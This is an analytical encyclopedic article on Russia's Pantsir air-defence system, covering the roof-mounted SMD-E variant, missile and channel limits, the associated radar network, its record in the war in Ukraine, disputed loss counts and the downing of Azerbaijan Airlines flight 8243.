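The Pantsir-SMD-E is the version KBP designed specifically against mass drone attacks. Rostec (2024) presented it at the Army-2024 exhibition on 12 August 2024. It consists of a turret on a frame, light enough to stand on a roof, and a separate surveillance radar, with no truck or guns. In *IDEX 2025*, written for Janes, Petrov (2025) reports that leaving out the eight-wheeled truck cuts the production cost significantly and that one surveillance radar can serve up to four turrets.

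According to Morris's *Army-2024* (2024), the surveillance radar detects targets, tracks them automatically, identifies whose they are and passes the data to a turret. It can detect a target of one square metre at 45 km and track up to 40 targets at once. The turret's own search radar tracks up to 20, and its fire-control radar tracks four and guides four missiles. Altair's *Pancir-SMD-Je z 48 pociskami rakietowymi* (2025) gives the turret's search radar a range of 40 km against small targets. That seems optimistic unless "small" means something close to a light aircraft, since even the surveillance radar's range falls from 45 km to 14 km for a target of 0.01 square metres.

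The turret takes either of two missiles, or a mixture:

| | 57E6-E, standard | TKB-1055, small |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.2 to 20 km | 0.5 to 7 km |
| Target altitude | 15 m to 15 km | 15 m to 5 km |
| Maximum load | 12 | 48 |

A single operator controls the turret from a shelter up to 500 metres away, using a briefcase-sized console connected by fibre-optic cable. The cable emits no radio signal that an enemy could locate or jam, although the radars still do. The operator can point the cameras to assess what is in the air, which suggests that a person plays some part in identifying targets. Neither Morris nor Petrov states whether the operator has to approve each launch. Petrov's remark that "all modules require one operator" could mean one person per turret or one for all four. If it means one for all four, that person would oversee up to sixteen missiles in flight.

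Rostec also advertises that the system automatically assesses whether a shot has succeeded. If the computer detects from the radar track that a drone is falling, the system could free the channel for the next target instead of firing a second missile.

Removing the guns saves money but leaves a gap at close range, because the small missile cannot hit anything closer than 500 metres. A Pantsir-S would use its cannon at that distance. Trevithick finds the choice curious, because Ukraine has shown that anti-aircraft guns are a cheap and effective defence against drones. Janes has published conflicting accounts of whether the SMD has guns. Fiorenza (2026), in *Russia receives another batch of Pantsir air defence systems*, calls it a "gun and missile" system, while Petrov, who reported from the exhibition stand, writes that KBP removed the twin 30 mm cannons. Lenta.ru's *Названо оружие для отражения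 массированных атак* (2026) also says the lack of guns distinguishes the SMD from the mobile Pantsir-S.

Chemezov said in June 2025 that soldiers testing the SMD-E in combat were very pleased with it. On 19 September 2025 Rostec (2025) announced the delivery of a batch of the Russian version, the Pantsir-SMD, together with a batch of the truck-mounted Pantsir-S. More Pantsir-S vehicles followed in March 2026, when Rostec (2026) said the system had shot down Western and Ukrainian missiles. Another batch of both types came in August. None of these announcements includes the number of systems in a batch. In September 2026 Rostec said that the SMD-E was "successfully" repelling mass attacks, but gave no figures.

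### When the missiles run out and when the channels do

Four times as many missiles do not always mean four times as many targets, because the number of guidance channels is still four. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measured performance. Suppose that each shot occupies a channel for $t = 10$ seconds, from assignment to impact, and that a group of targets enters the small missile's zone together and flies straight through it. The zone is $d = 6{,}500$ metres deep, from 7 km to 500 metres. With $M$ missiles, $C$ channels and targets flying at speed $v$, the number of shots is

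$$N=\min\left(M,\;C\left\lfloor\frac{d}{v\,t}\right\rfloor\right)$$

The brackets round down, since a shot that the channel cannot finish does not count.

| Target speed | Time in the zone | Shots four channels allow | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, propeller drone | 130 s | 52 | 48 missiles |
| 100 m/s, faster drone | 65 s | 24 | Channels |
| 250 m/s, cruise missile | 26 s | 8 | Channels |

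Against slow drones, the turret fires all 48 small missiles in two minutes and runs out before the last drones have crossed. Twelve standard missiles would have lasted only 30 seconds at the same rate, so the small missile is a real improvement against drones. It does not help against cruise missiles, because they arrive when the turret has fired only eight of the 48.

The result for slow drones depends heavily on the assumption that each shot takes ten seconds. At 11 seconds, the four channels would allow only 44 shots, so the channels, rather than the 48 missiles, would be the limit for slow drones too. At 15 seconds they would allow 32. Some missiles may also miss. If seven in ten hit, 48 missiles would bring down about 34 drones, and if the operator fires two at each target, the turret can engage only 24.

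To keep four channels in use at this pace, the system has to launch a missile every two and a half seconds, so an operator who approves each launch separately has only that long to look at the target. The operator would probably approve a whole group at once or accept whatever the computer proposed. Full automation would remove the delay for approval, but only more turrets would add missiles and channels, provided that the drones come within range of all of the turrets.

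### A network of small radars

Those turrets need early warning, particularly of drones that fly low behind trees and buildings. The holding offers a set of small radars for this purpose, which it calls the airspace control system. The radars can stand on towers, roofs or vehicles. www1.ru's *Враг не сможет неожиданно атаковать крылатыми ракетами* (2024) says the developer is the Tula design bureau that also makes Pantsir's search radar, and dates series production to 2023. TASS's *UAV detection system provides targeting for both Pantsir and Zubr* credits KBP instead. The antenna measures 1.0 by 1.2 metres, and Rosoboronexport gives a detection range of at least 30 km for small aircraft.

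The radars detect targets, process the echoes and send out the data without an operator, but they do not fire weapons. They can detect targets moving at 10 m/s or faster, the same lower limit as Pantsir's original fire-control radar.

In February 2026 Bekhan Ozdoev, who heads Rostec's weapons division, told TASS that the network can pass targets both to Pantsir and to Zubr, an anti-drone gun system. A Pantsir can also direct a Zubr. This gives a battery a cheaper weapon for drones that are not worth a missile. Altair reports that the data goes to an air-defence control centre, which selects how to respond. It does not specify how much of that selection is automatic.

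By September 2026 the holding had extended the scheme to several layers, listed in Lenta.ru's *«Ростех» рассказал о едином контуре ПВО с «Панцирями» и «Джигитами»* (2026). The radar network finds and classifies targets. The S1M and SMD-E engage them at a distance, and soldiers add flexibility with Verba shoulder-fired missiles, which they can put on a Dzhigit mount. TKB-1167 machine guns form the last line and can protect the Pantsirs themselves, which partly makes up for the SMD-E's lack of cannons. The holding says these guns detect and track targets autonomously, but does not say that they open fire autonomously.

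### Is there machine learning in Pantsir?

No public source appears to document machine learning inside Pantsir itself. The "elements of artificial intelligence" of 2018 belonged to the command system above it. Target ranking, the automatic assessment of a shot and the radar network's sorting of aircraft by type can all run on fixed rules, although engineers now often use trained models for sorting aircraft.

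In June 2026 Shvabe, another Rostec holding, showed a model of an anti-drone system in St Petersburg. A ground camera station sends an interceptor drone towards the target, and a neural network, a program trained on examples, steers it through the final stretch (TASS, 2026). Since Rostec advertises neural networks in this system, it would have a strong commercial reason to mention them in Pantsir, its best-known anti-drone weapon, if they were there. That it doesn't makes their absence somewhat more likely, but military secrecy could also explain the silence. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* likewise finds that Russia's advances are in drones and battlefield software, and that they automate narrow functions rather than the whole chain from detection to strike. Its main example is the V2U attack drone, which carries enough computing power to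 select targets itself and has no parts for an operator's radio link.

The closest evidence from Pantsir's own suppliers concerns the radar network. *Когнитивные региональные системы контроля воздушного пространства* (Хомяков, Логвинов and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a computing cluster with artificial intelligence to regional airspace control centres. Its four authors include the director and the chief engineer of the Tula radar bureau. The plan has five stages. The bureau would first archive and label radar data for training, then run the trained networks in a test mode cut off from the real control loop. In the third stage, the software would advise operators but would not be allowed to change how the equipment works. It would not adjust the radars' scanning until the fourth stage, and its listed tasks do not include firing weapons. One option in the plan uses Nvidia's A100 and H100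 chips, which American export rules bar from sale to Russia.

Labelling data is still the first step, which suggests that the network had no such trained models in routine use in 2025. The engineers say they want them partly because birds and insects create false targets.

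## The war in Ukraine and the defence of Russia, 2022 to 2026

Parts of Pantsir missiles turned up in eastern Ukraine in November 2014, and people filmed whole vehicles in separatist-held Luhansk in early 2015. Russia used the system on a large scale only after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 1 March a Pantsir-S1 got stuck in mud in the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops later destroyed it. On 4 March Ukrainians found another abandoned in the Mykolaiv region. A 38-tonne truck does poorly on soft ground, and Russia has since gone back to tracks for one variant, the Pantsir-SM-SV, which completed its tests in August 2024.

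According to RUSI, Russian crews also had orders in the first days of the invasion to treat everything in the air as friendly. This kept them from firing, and Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns. Within days, the air defenders switched to protecting important sites and the rule for unidentified aircraft changed. Ukrainian aircraft losses rose at once, although the Russian radars and computers were the same. Ukrainian pilots learned to stay below about 75 metres within 80 km of the front.

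### Pantsirs on Moscow's roofs

Photographs that appeared on 19 January 2023 showed Pantsirs on the roofs of the Defence Ministry and an education ministry building in Moscow. Ukraine had struck the Engels airbase, almost 500 km from its border, several times in 2022, so Moscow was plausibly within reach.

Putting a Pantsir on a roof gives its radar a clear view. If the vehicle is in a street with its antenna 5 metres up, and a 30-metre building stands 100 metres away, the building hides a drone approaching from behind it at an altitude of 100 metres until the drone is 380 metres from the vehicle. That is too close for any of Pantsir's missiles. From the roof, the same radar could detect the drone many kilometres away.

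Russia blamed two Ukrainian drones for explosions over the Kremlin's Senate building on 3 May 2023. A larger attack followed on 30 May. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said eight drones took part, of which electronic warfare diverted three and Pantsir shot down five. The attack still injured two people and caused light damage. If his count is right, the damage came from drones that crashed after being jammed or shot down.

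The roof deployments have continued. On 28 May 2026 a video showed a Mi-26 heavy helicopter helping to install a Pantsir-SMD-E, a version of the turret without a truck or guns, on Moscow's Nordstar Tower. It holds up to 48 small missiles, and people have to bring reloads up the building.

### Rostec's claims and the Ukrainian data

In March 2026 Rostec said Pantsir had shot down American ATACMS ballistic missiles, HARM missiles that home in on radars, rockets from the American HIMARS launcher, and British Storm Shadow and Ukrainian Flamingo cruise missiles, as well as drones. Rostec gave no numbers, dates or places.

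Russian state media reported new Pantsir software to counter HIMARS rockets in early 2023 and Storm Shadow missiles in the middle of that year. Such updates could plausibly make a difference because, according to RUSI, an air-defence network compares radar echoes with a library of known objects, and engineers have to keep updating the system as new weapons appear.

Data that the Ukrainian armed forces gave RUSI also points to a large improvement. In 2022, close to 70 percent of the guided rockets fired by HIMARS and similar launchers hit their targets. The share fell to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and was often close to 8 percent in 2025. Russian crews learned to switch off their radars when HARMs approached or, in densely defended sectors, to shoot the missiles down. They often intercept more than half of the Storm Shadows and comparable missiles in an attack. Ukraine has little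 reason to understate its weapons' success, except perhaps to persuade allies to send more, so this data is better evidence than Rostec's list.

However, the data does not show which system made each interception. S-400 crews, for instance, fired large numbers of missiles at the first ATACMS. RUSI attributes much of the later improvement to a better-integrated network that matches interceptors to targets. Pantsir has plausibly shot down at least one of each weapon on Rostec's list, but the data does not show how often.

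Ukraine's drone losses also cannot be attributed to Pantsir alone. According to RUSI, fewer than 10 percent of the munitions in Ukraine's long-range strikes have reached a target. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones against a well-protected site, about ten arrive, and their small warheads often do little damage. These figures reflect all of Russia's air defences, including the S-400, Buk, Tor and jammers. Some drones may also have broken down or lost their way for reasons unrelated to those defences.

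Sources disagree about how much Pantsir has contributed. RUSI writes that it has been less likely than Tor to destroy its target, but is cheaper and has improved. Ukraine's Security Service, the SSU, calls Pantsirs the most effective systems against Ukrainian long-range drones. The SSU was publicising how many Pantsirs it had destroyed, so its praise is weaker evidence than an enemy's praise would normally be.

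### Running short of missiles

Success on this scale requires many missiles. Ukrainian intelligence officers told RUSI in August 2025 that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it could make them. The shortfall was mainly in missiles for old systems such as Osa and for short-range ones, "especially Pantsir".

If Pantsirs had to stop 90 drones in one attack and fired two missiles at each, they would need 180 missiles. That is 15 full loads of the standard missile, but fewer than four of the small one. RUSI reports that Russian industry now gives the small missile the highest priority and is exploring a third type that is supposedly easier to produce.

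Ukraine often sends more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the air defences there before it fires cruise missiles or larger drones. RUSI prices each drone at $20,000 to $80,000, so a salvo of 100 to 150 costs between $2 million and $12 million. The SSU values a single Pantsir at $15 million to $20 million.

### How many Pantsirs has Russia lost?

The best-documented loss figures come from Oryx, an open-source project that counts a vehicle only if a photograph or video shows the loss. True losses are higher, since some are never photographed or filmed. Oryx's list, which Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022) keep up to date, contained at least 27 Pantsirs at the end of 2024. The count had reached 35 by late October 2025, 38 by February 2026 and 48 by June 2026.

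The SSU's claims are much larger. On 31 October 2025 its head, Vasyl Maliuk, said that Ukraine had destroyed about 48 percent of Russia's Pantsirs and that Russia built about 30 a year. Euromaidan Press' *Nearly half of Russia's elite Pantsir-S1 air defense systems destroyed* (2025) reports that the percentage covers the period since the start of 2025. In February 2026 the SSU said that its Alfa unit alone had halved the number of Pantsirs during 2025. The Ukrainian news agency UNN interpreted this in its headline to mean that Alfa accounted for half of the Pantsirs Russia lost that year.

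| Kind of figure | Pantsirs lost | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Visually confirmed, Oryx | 48 (40 destroyed, 6 damaged, 2 captured) | February 2022 to June 2026 |
| Ukrainian claim, October 2025 | About 48 percent of Russia's Pantsirs | January to October 2025 |
| Ukrainian claim, February 2026 | Half, by the Alfa unit alone | 2025 |
| Russian admission | No total appears to be public | – |

It is a coincidence that 48 appears both as a count and as a percentage.

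Outsiders cannot check Maliuk's 48 percent because the SSU has not said how many Pantsirs it started from. Russia's Aerospace Forces had 116 in January 2022, not counting any in the army or navy. If Russia then built 30 a year for three years and lost only the 27 that Oryx had confirmed, it would have had 179 at the start of 2025. Forty-eight percent of that total is about 86 vehicles, compared with about 56 if the percentage is applied to the original 116.

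Oryx's count rose by only eight over the same ten months. Some strikes leave no usable pictures, and Oryx may add others months later, but it would have had to miss about nine in ten losses for the figure of 86 to be right. UNN's reading fits the visual evidence much better, because Oryx added 11 Pantsirs between the end of 2024 and February 2026, and half of that is five or six.

Whether Russia's Pantsir fleet is growing or shrinking depends on which loss figure is right. Oryx's count of losses rose by 21 in the 18 months to June 2026, or 14 a year, which is less than half the annual output Maliuk gave. If Russia instead lost 86 in ten months, production replaced fewer than a third of them.

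### The strikes and deliveries of 2026

One of the best-documented Pantsir losses of 2026 was in Russia's Belgorod region. The Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform reports in *"Pantsir" burned inside Russia* (2026) that a Ukrainian artillery reconnaissance brigade attacked a Pantsir-S1 on duty in a field there in or shortly before early March. The crew hit neither the drone watching them nor the one that struck the vehicle. Russians driving past filmed the vehicle as it burned and its ammunition exploded. Unlike most of the Pantsirs lost in Libya, it was apparently in working order, but the footage does not show whether its radar had detected the drones.

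On 20 March Rostec announced a new batch of Pantsir-S vehicles, exactly a year after an earlier one. In *Rostec delivers Pantsir-S to Russian MoD*, Cranny-Evans (2026) considered the announcement alongside sites that Ukrainian military intelligence said it had struck since January, including a missile plant at Votkinsk and the Kapustin Yar test range. He concluded that it would take "a lot of Pantsir-S deliveries" to have much effect on Ukraine's campaign, because Russia has to defend a vast area against attacks from many directions.

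Another batch, containing both the Pantsir-S and the stationary SMD, followed on 19 August. Fiorenza quotes the commander of an air-defence unit in Russia's Northern Group of Troops as saying that his soldiers had used Pantsir for years and had quickly put the new vehicles on duty.

Ukrainian reports of strikes on Pantsirs came often that autumn:

- On 11 September UNN reported hits on two.
- On 4 November UNN reported hits on two more, in occupied Crimea.
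- At about the same time, Укрінформ's *Сили оборони уразили російський зенітний комплекс «Панцир-С1» вартістю $15 мільйонів* (2026) reported a hit on one near Ukraine's north-eastern border.
- On 20 November RBC-Ukraine relayed a General Staff statement about a Pantsir-S2 in Russia's Bryansk region that had been covering Russian sites against drones and missiles.
- On 27 November Militarnyi's *Raid Regiment Destroyed Russian Pantsir-S1 Air Defense System* (2026) credited drone operators with one more.

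That makes seven Pantsirs reported hit in eleven weeks, but only the last report uses the word "destroyed". The others use a Ukrainian or Russian word for "hit", which can mean anything from light damage to a burnt-out wreck. Even the Ukrainian command often does not know at first how badly a target was damaged. *Ukrainian forces strike 3 Russian ballistic missile launchers, air defense gun-missile system* (Rannou, 2026) reports that President Zelensky could confirm the destruction of only one of the three missile launchers struck in the same period.

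Meanwhile Ukrainian drones kept getting through. RBC-Ukraine reported on 20 November that they had attacked 15 large refineries since late October and cut Russia's oil refining by 45 percent. On 19 November Ukraine struck an oil pumping station in Tatarstan, 1,000 km from the front. Drones can do this much damage even when the interception rate is high. RUSI found that Ukraine looks for sites with weak air defences and flammable material, where a few small warheads can start a large fire. RUSI's interception rates date from 2025, though, and Russia may have been stopping a smaller share of drones by the following autumn.

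### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 of Azerbaijan Airlines left Baku for Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, with 67 people on board. The aircraft was damaged as it approached Grozny, then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed about 3 km from Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. According to Global Voices' *'Foreign metal objects' led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025), Russia first blamed a bird strike, although pictures of the wreckage already pointed to a missile.

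On 28 December President Putin telephoned Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, and apologised that the "tragic incident" had happened in Russian airspace. He did not say that Russia had caused it. The next day Aliyev said on state television that fire from the ground near Grozny had hit the aircraft, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Aliyev says that downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight was 'shot at from ground'* (2024) reports. He demanded that Russia admit responsibility.

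Putin went further on 9 October 2025, when he met Aliyev in Dushanbe. He said Russian air defences had launched two missiles during a Ukrainian drone attack and that these had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. He also mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system.

Kazakhstan leads the investigation because the aircraft crashed there. Its preliminary report of February 2025 found that foreign metal objects had damaged the aircraft. In an interim report that December, the investigators said the damage "was presumably caused by the impact of warhead elements", according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, but they could not establish where the warhead came from. They also found that fragments of an iron-based alloy had made the holes. Azerbaijan's state news agency, AZERTAC, takes the report as proof that the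 aircraft was shot down.

The interim findings therefore do not identify a Pantsir. That identification comes from other sources, including Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny*, which cites "preliminary investigation data" for both a Pantsir-S and Russian jamming of the aircraft. It is plausible and widely repeated, but the official inquiry has not confirmed it.

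In April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement over the AZAL plane crash that included compensation (Петрова, 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*). They attributed the crash to an "unintentional action by the air defense system", as translated in Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation*. In July Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the two countries had settled every question about the crash, according to Radio Azattyq.

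The Kazakh inquiry remained open after the settlement. In March, a deputy prime minister had said that investigators had all the technical results they needed from manufacturers and were entering the last phase, according to APA's *Investigation into AZAL plane crash in Aktau enters final stage* (2026). No final report appears to have come out by early December 2026.

None of these sources establishes what mode the air-defence system was in or who decided to fire. "Unintentional action by the air defense system" could describe a technical fault, a wrong automated decision or a mistake by the crew. RUSI counts the shooting down of the airliner among Russian operators' errors, but cites only a news report of Putin's admission. An anonymous letter to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval alleges that the Russian military ordered the strike and that communications equipment was faulty. MCAC, an intelligence-sharing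 centre in the US state of Maryland, summarises the letter in *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025), but nobody appears to have verified the letter's claims.

### How a crew can mistake an airliner for a drone

Neither airliners nor Ukrainian drones answer a Pantsir's friend-or-foe query. Suppose nine drones and one airliner approach during an alert. A crew that fires at every track that doesn't answer will be right nine times out of ten, but it will also fire at the airliner. On a quiet day, nearly every aircraft near an airport that doesn't answer is civilian, so a crew following the same rule would fire almost entirely at civilian aircraft.

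There are other ways to tell the two apart. An airliner returns a much stronger radar echo than most drones, usually flies higher and faster, and broadcasts its identity and position on civilian frequencies. But on its final approach it may slow to about 70 m/s and descend to a few hundred metres, much like a large propeller drone. A strong echo does not rule out a drone, because Ukraine has also turned light aircraft into long-range drones. If Russia jams satellite navigation to stop the drones, an airliner may stray from its expected route or broadcast a false position.

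The crew then depends on air traffic controllers, who know which flights are due. Their information reaches the vehicle through a command post, and if a link fails, the crew has only its own radar and cameras. Closing the airport when an alert begins is a simpler safeguard, since it keeps airliners away without anyone having to identify them.

Russian military aircraft are also at risk, although they should be easier to recognise. On 21 June 2024, during a Ukrainian attack with aerial and naval drones, a Russian Pantsir-S1 reportedly shot down a Russian Ka-29 naval helicopter over Crimea, killing all four crew members. The explanation for the airliner does not apply here, because a Ka-29 should carry a transponder that identifies it as friendly. The transponder may have been off or broken, or the Pantsir crew may have fired despite a correct reply.
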